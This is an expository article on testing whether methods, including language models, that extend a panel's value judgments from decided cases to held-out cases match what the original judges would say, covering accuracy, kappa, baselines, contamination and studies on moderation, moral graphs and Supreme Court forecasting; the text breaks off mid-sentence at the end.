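# Testing whether value judgments extended from cases match what the original judges would say

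## Cases, judges and what counts as a match

People who want their values to guide later decisions can write those values down as rules, or they can decide a set of cases and leave the verdicts as a guide. If they leave verdicts, somebody or something has to extend them to cases that these original judges never saw. The extension method can be a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text), a statistical model, or other people who treat the earlier decisions as precedents. It succeeds if it gives the verdicts the original judges would have given. Testing this takes some care because judges disagree with one another and a method can score well without having learned anything from the cases.

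### Why collect verdicts instead of writing rules

AI companies mostly use written principles to state the values they want their models to have. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, and Anthropic trains its Claude models with a list of principles that it calls a constitution. Somebody still has to apply these principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) uses three categories from Buyl and colleagues: the relevant principles all point to one answer, they conflict, or none of them settles the matter. In the last two cases, whoever applies the principles has to use discretion, and two people can use it differently.

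Experiments with language models give some idea of how much judges can disagree when applying the same written principles. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the whole Model Spec and asked each one whether particular responses complied with it. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into plain rules and had five models judge 1,000 real conversations against them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

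Neither figure carries over directly to human readers. Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to force a choice between two values. He and colleagues counted a single dissenter as disagreement, and they could reduce the disagreement by telling the models how to read the rules, for instance broadly or narrowly. But in each experiment all the models worked from the same text and still disagreed, so the text alone did not determine the answer.

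Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed cases as a complement to principles and applied the idea to an assistant that receives legal questions. They began with 33 seed cases, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what legal strategy the company should follow. In six workshops, twenty legal experts considered five kinds of response: a content-policy warning, a refusal that refers the user to a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. The experts explained which responses they found appropriate and which details of the case their choice depended on. For the game company, these details included where it operates and whether minors play its games.

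GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then rewrote seed cases by varying those details. In one version of the game company case, the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect data for themselves, and in a third they share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate each response to a case from 1 to 5 for appropriateness and for likely harm. The rated cases make up the repository, and a developer can use them as precedents when an AI system is given a question that nobody has rated.

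Cases are useful partly because people can agree on the result without agreeing on why. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, connects the proposal with what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people with different moral views accept the same result, and perhaps a narrow explanation for it, but leave the deeper principle open. Cases also give content to words like "fair", which a model would otherwise have to interpret based on their meaning in its training text.

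Caputo reports an old objection to this, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A father takes off his hat on entering a church to teach his son to do the same, but the boy cannot tell from the act alone which features of it he should copy. Sunstein concedes the general point that everything resembles everything else in countless ways, so reasoning from cases needs a criterion of relevant similarity, which the cases do not supply. Many policies can therefore fit every verdict in a repository and still give different verdicts on the next case. The stored verdicts do not show which of those policies a method will follow, which is the reason for testing the method on cases outside the repository.

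In practice, people combine rules and cases. The Model Spec pairs principles with examples of how to apply them (*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, 2026). Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, observed 19 workshops with OpenAI in which nine mental health experts sorted example queries, then drafted and voted on rules. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, had people and language models decide new cases directly from past decisions, without drafting rules.

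### Nine judges and 500 situations

Suppose nine judges read 500 situations in which a user asks an assistant for legal advice. Each judge decides whether the assistant should give the advice ("allow") or withhold it ("refuse") in each situation, which makes 4,500 verdicts. A researcher picks 400 of the situations at random and gives the extension method these situations and the judges' verdicts on them. These are the stored cases. The other 100 are the held-out cases. For these, the method receives only the descriptions, and the researcher keeps the verdicts back for scoring.

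The test is meant to compare a method's verdicts with those the judges would give on new cases. Those verdicts can't be observed, so held-out cases, which the judges have already decided, stand in for new ones. They are a fair substitute only to the extent that they resemble the situations where the method will later be used. Held-out cases can also be too easy. If the researcher produced the 500 situations as Feng and colleagues propose, by varying the details of a few dozen seeds, a random split will put near-copies of the same situation in both the held-out set and the set given to the method. The method can then do well by copying the verdict from the most similar case it was given. Keeping all variations of a seed in the same set prevents this.

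Fidelity is how closely the method's verdicts on new cases match those the judges give, or would give. A method is consistent if its verdicts fit one another and the stored cases, whether or not the judges would share them. Fidelity also differs from being morally right, since nine judges can all be wrong, and a method that reproduces their mistake has high fidelity. Fidelity here covers only verdicts, not the reasons for them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that most of the models it examines track the human majority's verdicts closely but select different moral grounds from those the human judges select.

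### One judge, the majority or the spread

When all nine judges agree on a case, a match is the verdict they share. When they split, "the verdict these judges would give" can mean one named judge's answer, the majority's answer, or the spread of answers across the panel, such as five for "allow" and four for "refuse". *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement among human labellers, sorts methods partly by which of these targets they predict. It also lists a group's answer as a target, with one prediction for each age group, for example, but within a single panel that is again a majority or a spread, taken over fewer people.

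In an example held-out situation, judges 1 to 5 answered "allow" and judges 6 to 9 answered "refuse". Here are three predictions for it.

| Prediction | Majority verdict | Named judges matched | Error in the share answering "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine allow | right | 5 of 9 | 4/9 |
| Judges 1–4 allow, 5–9 refuse | wrong | 8 of 9 | 1/9 |
| Judges 5–9 allow, 1–4 refuse | right | 1 of 9 | 0 |

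Predicting "allow" for all nine judges gets the majority right but four judges wrong. The prediction that errs only on judge 5 is right about the other eight, but that one error gives the wrong majority. A prediction can also match both the majority and the spread exactly and still be wrong about eight of the nine judges.

The last column gives the distance between the predicted and actual shares of "allow" answers, the same measure *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses to compare models with people on moral dilemmas. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that scored predictions of the spread of answers separately from predictions of each named judge's answers. For some of the data, the competition scored the spread by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences over all possible answers. With only two possible answers,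 this is twice the figure in the table.

A method that correctly predicted every named judge's answer would also get the majority and the spread right, and some teams in that competition derived their spreads from predictions for individuals. But a method can get the majority and the spread right while getting individual judges wrong, as the bottom row of the table shows.

These differences appear in real data. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, report the results of EXIST 2023, a competition on detecting sexism in tweets, for which six people had labelled each tweet. The team that ranked first against the majority labels ranked only 14th to 16th against the spread of labels. A bare "sexist" or "not sexist" doesn't show how many of the six would agree. On identifying sexism, the best system that gave bare labels scored 57.3 against the spread, while the best that gave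 graded answers scored 64.2. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models that choose between kidney patients: they often match the majority's choice in clear cases, but tend to give one fixed recommendation where people remain divided.

The choice of target depends on how the verdicts will be used. An assistant that treats all users alike needs one verdict per situation. The majority answer is the obvious candidate, and with nine judges and two answers there is always a majority. An assistant that acts for a particular person needs that person's answer. The majority target counts a 5 to 4 case the same as a unanimous one, so a developer who wants to send contested situations to a human, or to know how many judges a decision overrides, needs the spread of answers.

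### Accuracy, floor and kappa

Accuracy is the share of held-out cases on which the method's verdict matches the target verdict. If the method matches the panel's majority on 83 of the 100 held-out cases, its accuracy against the majority is 83%. To measure accuracy against a named judge, the researcher compares the method's verdicts with that judge's own verdicts on the same 100 cases.

How good an accuracy of 83% is depends on the floor, which is the score a method reaches without using the stored cases in any informative way. The simplest floor comes from always giving the most common verdict. Leonardelli and colleagues set this floor for their competition, along with another from random answers. For predicting the spread of judges' answers, they set a floor by giving every item the most frequent distribution in the training data. The ceiling, the best score any method could reach, can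 be below 100% because judges differ from one another and from their own earlier answers.

Suppose now that the majority verdict is "allow" in 90 of the 100 held-out cases. A method that always returns "allow" has an accuracy of 90%, and it would return the same thing if the stored cases were blank. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Like many measures of agreement, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) sets out, it takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most there could be:

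kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement, which here is the accuracy. C is the agreement expected by chance, if the method's answers were unrelated to the judges' but kept the same proportions. It equals the share of cases in which the method returns "allow" times the share in which the judges' verdict is "allow", plus the same product for "refuse". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

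For the method that always returns "allow", C is 1.00 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90. A is also 0.90, so kappa is 0 / 0.10 = 0.

Another method returns "refuse" ten times and is right five times. It misses five refusals and wrongly refuses in five other cases, so its accuracy is also 90%. But C is now 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Unlike the other method, it identifies some of the cases in which the judges would withhold the advice.

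Lopsided data of this kind are common. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fail when recommending products. The two providers' failures fell into the same category 95.1% of the time, but one category held about 96% of all failures, so chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement, and kappa was 0.29. With more than two raters, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which computes chance agreement from all the raters' pooled answers. On that measure, the three models that Zhang and colleagues asked to apply the Model Spec reached 0.42, which looks much weaker than 70%.

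Kappa also has a weakness when one verdict is rare. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 items for one attribute, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly all the scores were the same. That zero is weak evidence against the raters, since the items gave them little chance to show that they could tell one score from another. Some measures stay high in such conditions, including PABAK, which fixes C at 0.5. But PABAK is unsuitable for testing an extension method, because the method that always returns "allow" would score (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 without learning anything from the judges.

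It is safer to report accuracy, floor and kappa together, along with the number of cases that have the rarer verdict. If 10 of 100 held-out cases are refusals, a method that catches six of them instead of five, and wrongly refuses four other cases instead of five, raises its kappa from 0.44 to 0.56 by getting only two more cases right. A researcher can get a steadier kappa by holding out more situations that the panel refused, but this also changes the floor, so kappas from the two sets of cases are no longer directly comparable.

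## Predicting a group's decisions on held-out cases

Chen and Zhang tested an extension method on held-out cases from five real groups. In the final version of their study, published in 2025, people and a language model decided held-out cases guided by either stored cases or written rules, so the study also compares the two.

### From 15 past cases to a verdict

Chen and Zhang's method, case law grounding, first searches for stored cases that resemble the new one. A program converts the text of each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then retrieves the 15 stored cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case's.

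Next, a person or a language model reads each of the 15 cases with its verdict and decides whether it is a precedent, meaning that its circumstances are similar enough to support the same verdict in the new case. A case that differs in some critical detail is not a precedent, even if both cases would end the same way. For instance, a case about a minor may be a poor precedent for one about an adult.

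In the last step, the new case gets the most common verdict among the selected precedents, and the reader who selected them can't override it. If two verdicts tie, the new case gets the one with the closest precedent. If the reader selected no precedents, it gets the verdict of the closest of the 15 cases. For example, suppose a new comment advertises a chat server for a video game, and the reader selects five precedents. If moderators removed four of those comments and kept one, the method returns "remove".

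Chen and Zhang tried this on two tasks. In the first, the verdict was whether to keep or remove a comment in one of three Reddit communities: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask who is at fault in a personal conflict. In the second, the verdict was one of two groups' rating, from 1 to 5, of how toxic a social media post is. People in both groups had seen toxic posts, but only those in one group had been the target of one.

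For each of the five groups, Chen and Zhang randomly drew 10% of the data as stored cases and another 10% as held-out cases. They recruited 95 participants, 35 from Reddit and 60 from the survey platform Prolific, and gave each one ten cases to decide. Participants without stored cases used the community's published guidelines or, for toxicity, rules based on the original raters' instructions. OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview did the same tasks. It judged each of the 15 retrieved cases in a separate prompt that did not include its other answers.

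### Precedents against written rules

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy people and the language model gained by using binding precedents instead of rules.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Saw toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
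| Saw toxic posts, also a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains in four of the five groups were statistically significant, for both people and the model. Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole differs because its moderators were lenient and tended to keep doubtful comments, which left less for precedents to clarify, but they didn't test this. The result there is also compatible with a real but smaller gain, particularly for the language model.

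After picking precedents, the participants who saw stored cases also made their own decision, which the precedents did not bind. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with rules. So people could pick useful precedents but apparently lost the benefit by deciding for themselves. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions were 20.0 points more accurate than decisions made with rules, while binding precedents brought no significant gain.

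This comparison is weaker than it looks because Chen and Zhang tested binding precedents and free decisions each against rules, but report no direct test of one against the other. Two effects of nearly the same size can produce one significant result and one non-significant result. Still, anyone who plans to show a decision-maker past cases only as examples should test that use separately, since the gains in the table come from binding precedents. Binding precedents also pass on any mistakes in the stored verdicts.

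The language model worked only with binding precedents, because Chen and Zhang could not fit all 15 cases into one prompt. Newer models can take in far more text. They may also apply written rules better than gpt-4-turbo-preview did, so its gains in the table may not hold for them.

### Nearest neighbours and the oracle

Chen and Zhang test whether selecting precedents improves accuracy by comparing their method with a simpler one, usually called k-nearest neighbours, which treats every retrieved case as a precedent and takes the most common verdict. Any accuracy beyond that of the simpler method comes from the selection. If a method only equals its nearest-neighbour score, the person or model that selects precedents in the second step could be left out.

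They also plot an upper limit, which they call the oracle. It counts a held-out case as correct whenever at least one retrieved case has the right verdict, since a perfect selector could choose that case alone. The oracle is informative when the program retrieves only one or three cases. If none of them has the right verdict, better selection could not have helped, and the problem is in the retrieval or the collection of cases.

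The oracle score provides very little information when the program retrieves 15 cases and there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose the right verdict appears in only a fifth of the stored cases and the program retrieves cases at random. The chance that all 15 have the wrong verdict is 0.8^15, or about 3.5%, so the oracle would still score above 96%. The oracle also differs from the ceiling because it doesn't account for judges who disagree or change their minds.

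Chen and Zhang estimated accuracy for smaller numbers of retrieved cases by ignoring any selected precedent that fell outside the smaller set. Accuracy levelled off at three cases for one of the toxicity groups and at five for r/Coronavirus, and it was still rising at ten for r/Games. None of the differences between neighbouring sizes was significant. Choosing the best number requires a third set of decided cases. Choosing it on the held-out cases makes the final score too high, because the choice partly fits chance features of that sample.

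### Whose verdicts counted as correct

For the Reddit comments, the correct verdict was what the moderators had actually done. These decisions had consequences for the community, which is an advantage over answers given for an experiment. But the record can be hard to interpret. A comment may have stayed up because a moderator approved it or because no moderator looked at it. A single recorded decision also doesn't show whether the community's other moderators would have agreed.

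For toxicity, the correct verdict was the group's mean rating, rounded to the nearest whole number. This differs from the majority rating, the spread of ratings or a particular judge's answer, and it can produce a verdict that nobody gave. If three people rate a post 1 and two rate it 5, the mean is 2.6 and the correct verdict is 3. Accuracy also counts predictions of 4 and 5 for that post as equally wrong.

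The participants were not the original judges in either task. The Reddit participants said they frequented the community, but they did not have to be moderators. The original toxicity ratings came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another platform for paid online tasks. Chen and Zhang matched their Prolific participants to these raters by asking whether they had seen toxic posts and whether they had been a target.

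This limits what the comparison with rules can show, though it is not a defect in a test of an extension method, which is supposed to let somebody else give the judges' verdicts. Participants may have done badly with the rules because the rules left too much open, or because they read the rules by ordinary members' standards when the moderators would have read them more strictly or more leniently. In the second case, the moderators might have reproduced their decisions quite well from the rules alone. A researcher could find out by having the moderators decide the held-out comments again with the same rules.

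### What ten cases can show

Accuracy on a sample of held-out cases is an estimate of accuracy on all the cases the researcher could have drawn. If a method has accuracy p on n independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 25 points either way for 10 cases, 8 points for 100 and 4 points for 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula is crude for very small samples, and for 10 cases it puts the upper limit above 100%. Wilson's method avoids this and gives a range of about 49% to 94% for eight right answers out of ten.

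Everyone who judged r/Coronavirus comments worked on the same batch of ten. Chen and Zhang aimed for three people per batch under each kind of guidance, which would give 30 answers with precedents and 30 with rules. A gain of 23.3 points would then be a difference of seven answers. Thirty answers about ten comments also carry less information than answers about 30 different comments, because if precedents happen to be unusually helpful for two or three of the ten, all three people benefit. The result is some evidence about those comments and much weaker evidence about the community's moderation in general. The results for r/Games, which had two batches, and r/AmItheAsshole, which had three, are only slightly more reliable.

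All ten gains in the table are positive, which is more persuasive. They aren't independent either, though, because people and the language model used the same stored cases.

Testing two methods on the same held-out cases gives a more precise comparison, because only the cases that just one method gets right affect the difference. Suppose method A is right on 80 of 100 cases and method B on 70, with 15 cases that only A gets right and 5 that only B gets right. The margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 8.5 points, so A is probably better. If each method had decided a separate sample of 100 cases, the margin would be about 12 points, and the same lead could be due to chance.

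### Which cases to hold out

A larger sample doesn't help if the held-out cases are unlike the ones the method will be used on. Chen and Zhang chose theirs at random, so stored and held-out comments came from the same communities and the same period. A good score on this split supports using the method on more cases of the same sort. For the legal assistant with nine judges and 500 situations, it would be little evidence that the method can predict the judges' answers to questions about a law passed next year, or about tenancy disputes if the stored cases include none.

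Splitting by time comes closer to how people use most extension methods. The researcher stores the decisions made up to some date and holds out the later ones. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) explains that this matters for the US Supreme Court because cases in the same yearly term share influences such as the public mood, the government's attitude to the Court and relations among the nine justices. If a random split puts some of a term's cases in the training data, a model can learn these influences and use them to predict the term's other cases, so it would score higher than it could on a term that hasn't begun.

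In a time split, the judges' views may change between the earlier and later cases. If accuracy falls from one year to the next, the method may be extending the old verdicts badly, or it may be extending them well while the judges now think differently. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by giving the judges some of the old cases again alongside the new ones.

The most demanding split is by distance from the stored cases. A researcher can use embeddings to measure how far each held-out case lies from its nearest stored case, and report accuracy separately for near and far cases. However, embeddings measure how similar two texts are, and two nearly identical texts can differ in the one detail that decides the verdict. A researcher can also hold out a whole category. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) collected judgments of blame, support or neutrality on 300 scenarios in which somebody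 breaks at least one of the philosopher Bernard Gert's moral rules. With such data, a researcher could hold out every scenario that involves deception and test whether a method can predict the judgments from scenarios about other kinds of wrongdoing.

*MoralReason* tests language models on scenarios that differ in kind from those in training. It reports gains of 0.757 in an alignment score for utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their consequences, and 0.450 for deontological ethics, which judges them by duties. The score measures how well a model's decisions fit an ethical theory, so a model could score very well and still poorly match the decisions of any actual group of people, most of whom follow no single theory.

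### Moral graphs in unseen contexts

Generalisation to new contexts matters a great deal for the moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in particular contexts. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) built one with 500 participants chosen to represent the US population. Each picked one of three questions a user might ask an AI system: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

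Each participant talked with GPT-4 to work out what they thought one should pay attention to when answering, and the result became a "values card". GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If a majority agreed for a given context, such as advising someone in distress, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for a context, they used PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a value higher if arrows point to it from values that also have arrows pointing to them.

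To show that the values generalise, the researchers gave participants a mixture of cards from their own question and the other two, and asked which were wise to apply to their own question. Participants chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other questions 38.3% of the time. But the program had picked the cards partly for their similarity to the value each participant had already stated, so it is less surprising that a card's origin made no difference.

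More importantly, this doesn't test the arrows. The graph is distinctive because it ranks values in a context, and participants chose acceptable values without ranking them. The other evidence is a single conversation with GPT-4, in which one of the researchers played the user and the model chose its values from the graph. Nobody compared its choices with what participants would have wanted. When the paper appeared, its researchers were still training a model on a larger graph. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal by the same team, Klingefjord planned to have crowd workers evaluate such a model, but the grant's final report gives no results.

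Neither source reports a test of whether a moral graph predicts people's rankings in contexts they had not judged. A fairly simple test would be to remove all votes for some contexts, build the graph from the rest, and use it to predict which of two values most participants rank higher in the missing contexts. The researcher should compare the graph's predictions with those of a rule that always picks the value the story presents as wiser. That rule might do well, because GPT-4 wrote each story so that the change of values would look like a gain in wisdom. The held-out votes should therefore include pairs for which the majority rejected the story, and some for which the story runs in the opposite direction. The existing graph is also small for this purpose. With 20 of its 100 arrows held out, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

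### Verdicts the model may have read

When the extension method is a language model, leaving a verdict out of the prompt may not be enough to hide it. Developers train these models on huge collections of internet text, which can include published research data. If the training text included the file with the judges' verdicts, the model may reproduce a verdict from memory. Even without the file, the training text may have included a discussion of the case that reveals the outcome. This problem, known as contamination, can make a method appear to have learned to extend the stored cases when it has only recalled the answers.

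Chen and Zhang took their cases from two datasets other researchers published in 2021, and gpt-4-turbo-preview came out in late 2023, so its training data may have included those cases. But such contamination is a poor explanation for the advantage of precedents over rules. With rules, the model gave the verdict itself, so it could have answered from memory. With precedents, it only marked each retrieved case as relevant or not, so a remembered verdict could help only by influencing which cases it marked as relevant. If anything, contamination should have narrowed the gap, though it could have raised accuracy in both conditions.

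A simple check is to have the model decide the held-out cases without any stored cases. Its score is the baseline, which can be well above the score from always giving the most common verdict. A high baseline doesn't prove contamination, since a model can pick up from its training data that gaming communities dislike advertising without having seen the verdicts. But only improvement over the baseline can be credited to the stored cases. To rule out remembered verdicts, the researcher needs cases that the judges decided after the model's training ended, and has to keep the model from looking them up online. It is best to record the predictions before the judges decide, because then there is no verdict to find.

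### Forecasts of the US Supreme Court

Forecasters can make such predictions about the Supreme Court every year because lawyers file their arguments months before the ruling, each justice's earlier votes are public, and in most cases the justices vote either to affirm or reverse a lower court's decision. Reversals are more common, partly because the Court tends to take cases in which it suspects a mistake. Feldman (2026) notes that the side that appeals to the Court has historically won at least 66% of the time, so a forecaster who always picks that side already does fairly well.

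Stiglitz describes a competition, reported in 2004, in which Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared how well an algorithm and legal experts predicted the Supreme Court's decisions in an upcoming term. The algorithm used six facts about each case, including the issue, the type of party on each side and whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who predicted only cases in their own fields and did so before oral argument. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, later tested a statistical model on nearly two centuries of past rulings, using only information from before each decision. Stiglitz trained a language model, Llama 3.1, on the 2010 through 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term.

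| Forecaster | Terms tested | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruger and colleagues, algorithm | 2002 | 67% | 75% |
| Ruger and colleagues, experts | 2002 | 68% | 59% |
| Katz and colleagues | 1816–2015 | 72% | 70% |
| Stiglitz, language model | 2024 | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS, a public forecasting site | 2024 | 81% | 76% |
| Always "reverse" | 2024 | 65% | 73% |

In the 2002 term, the algorithm and the experts predicted votes about equally well, but the algorithm predicted case outcomes much more accurately. Even the majority forecast of the experts on each case was right only 66% of the time. As with the panel of nine judges, a few wrongly predicted votes are enough to get the outcome wrong if, as Feldman notes, they are those of the justices who decide a close case.

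Stiglitz's model predicted case outcomes more accurately than both the earlier algorithms and the human forecasters, but the Court decided fewer than 60 cases that term, so the model's 82% accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points. It got about five more cases right than always answering "reverse" would have, and three or four more than the human forecasters. The evidence from votes is somewhat stronger and clearly shows that the model learned something beyond the Court's habit of reversing. It identified 61% of the votes to affirm and 81% of the votes to reverse, which gives a kappa of about 0.42.

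The model also gave probabilities, which Stiglitz evaluated with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (lower is better). The model scored 0.17, against 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of a reversal. A harder baseline to beat is a forecaster who gives every vote a 65% chance of reversal without reading anything about the case, which would score about 0.23.

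Ruger and colleagues and the FantasySCOTUS users forecast rulings that had not yet come out. Stiglitz tested the model after the term ended, on rulings kept out of its training. Llama 3.1 dates from before the 2024 term, so the base model was not trained on those rulings. But Stiglitz used other language models to turn the legal documents into structured summaries, and if one of them was recent enough to have been trained on a ruling, its summary could have reflected that ruling. Stiglitz has since begun publishing forecasts for the following term before the rulings come out, which removes this doubt.

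Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 predict every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term began, so they could not have learned the rulings in training, though a model with web search might still have found them. The usual accuracy figures overstated the models' ability. Much of their success with individual votes came from knowing which justices usually side with each other. They also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court then settled on narrow technical grounds. This is a serious failing in an extension method, because it means predicting the judges from their reputation when the details of the case should have changed the answer.

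National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published its forecasts before the ruling so that no tool could draw on the opinion. Three commercial legal AI tools received the same documents in a case about police use of phone location data. All three predicted a reversal, but they disagreed about two of the justices. A single case can't show much about accuracy, and this one shows even less than most because always answering "reverse" gives the same prediction. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025), run with *The Economist*, had people compete against language models on several cases from the same term.

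The scores for the Court don't carry over directly to other groups of judges. The Court takes unusually hard cases, which lowers the scores. But Stiglitz's model also had access to the justices' questions at oral argument, which often hint at how they will vote. Stiglitz trained a second version without the transcripts and found that the transcripts had raised accuracy by more than ten points for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. An assistant extending nine people's verdicts to a new legal question will usually have no such hints, because none of the nine has seen the question.

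## Predicting one person's decisions on held-out cases

Researchers have tried to predict one person's verdicts by giving language models that person's past decisions of the same kind, an interview with them, or an interview combined with survey answers. The interview studies test whether a description of the person can replace a store of past decisions, which would spare people from deciding hundreds of cases.

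The baseline matters even more for individuals than for groups. A method can score well by predicting the same popular answers for everyone, so it has learned something about a particular person only if it beats that baseline.

### Twenty choices between kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* includes a test with 132 people who had each decided 40 cases. In each case, two patients needed the only available kidney, and the person chose between them knowing each patient's age, number of dependants and number of drinks a day before diagnosis. These details varied at random, and everyone saw a different series of cases.

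The researchers showed eight language models 20 of a person's choices and had them predict the other 20 as if they were that person. For comparison, they fitted two simple statistical models, a decision tree and a small neural network, to the same 20 choices. The decision tree reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients. They also ran a version in which people could flip a coin instead of choosing.

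The stored cases hardly helped the language models. The eight models' accuracy, as a simple average, was 58.6% without the 20 stored choices and 58.4% with them. Four models improved, Gemini 2.5 Pro by the most (5.8 points), and four got worse.

The table also includes a separate test, in which methods learned from the first 30 choices of all 132 people together and predicted the last ten.

| Method | Learned from | Accuracy, two options | Accuracy, coin flip allowed |
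|---|---|---|---|
| Eight language models, prompted | 20 choices by the person | 51.0–64.2% | 42.8–54.5% |
| Decision tree | 20 choices by the person | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Small neural network | 20 choices by the person | 82.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen-3-14B, fine-tuned | 30 choices by each of 132 people | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| Decision tree | 30 choices by each of 132 people | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Small neural network | 30 choices by each of 132 people | 76.6% | 66.6% |

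The methods in the bottom three rows used data about the patients but not about the person choosing, so they could only learn what people in general prefer. Their accuracy is a baseline for individual prediction, and it is high. With two options, a decision tree fitted to one person did no better than one fitted to everybody, while the neural network gained about six percentage points from individual fitting. Most of the network's 82.4% accuracy therefore reflects preferences these people share, such as favouring younger patients. The gain was larger when people could flip a coin, perhaps because they differ in how readily they do so. These comparisons are rough because the two tests used different numbers of stored and held-out cases.

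The prompted language models fell well short of this floor, so their main problem was that they failed to predict what most of the 132 people preferred, not that they failed to tell one person from another. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, raised Qwen-3-14B from 58.0% to 76.7%, so a fairly small language model can learn the general pattern. Even the fine-tuned models learned little about when people hesitate. In more than 60% of the cases where they predicted a coin flip, the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than three quarters of the actual coin flips.

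All eight prompted models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may make better use of 20 examples. The statistical models also had an advantage they would lose in many other settings, because a kidney case consists of six numbers. Fitting a decision tree to descriptions of legal situations requires first deciding which details to record, and making that decision is a large part of what an extension method is supposed to do. Finally, 82.4% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks, since people do not always make the same choice when they see the same kidney case again.

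### An hour's interview and 25 dilemmas

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) gave the model an interview with each person but none of their past decisions. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. It asked everyone ten questions on set themes, such as fears, boundaries with other people and conflicts between values, then three to five follow-up questions about their answers.

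Afterwards, the participants answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer. One was about how to respond to a friend who repeatedly cancels. Seventeen were multiple choice, seven used a five-point scale and one required a ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5 then predicted each person's answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| Full transcript | 40.0% |
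| Interviewer's summary of the person | 38.8% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

Even with no information about the person, GPT-5 did better than random guessing, which would score about 25%. Its score was only 0.8 points higher with the full interview transcript, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 4.1, so a gain of two or three points is still possible.

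The last 26 participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions, one of which asked for a rule they usually follow and a time when they broke it. GPT-5 predicted these participants' decisions with 39.4% accuracy when given the fixed follow-up answers and 40.2% when given the adaptive ones instead. It cited the fixed answers in 59% of its predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, but its accuracy did not improve.

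Su and colleagues recruited participants in two groups, and the results show why more than one baseline is useful. In the first group of 20, guessing the most common answer scored 35.8% and GPT-5 without information about the participant scored 42.7%. In the second group of 26, the order reversed, with 42.6% for the most common answer and 36.5% for GPT-5. Predictions from the full interview transcript scored about 40% in both groups. With only one group and one baseline, a researcher could have reported that the interview raised accuracy by about four points or lowered it by nearly three.

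### Two audits of the transcripts

A wrong prediction can mean that the transcript lacked the necessary information, or that the model overlooked or misread it. To find out which, Su and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the 453 wrong predictions that GPT-5 had made from full transcripts on the multiple-choice dilemmas. For each one, the auditor saw the transcript, the person's answer, the prediction, and GPT-5's reasoning and supporting quotations. It then worked through up to three questions:

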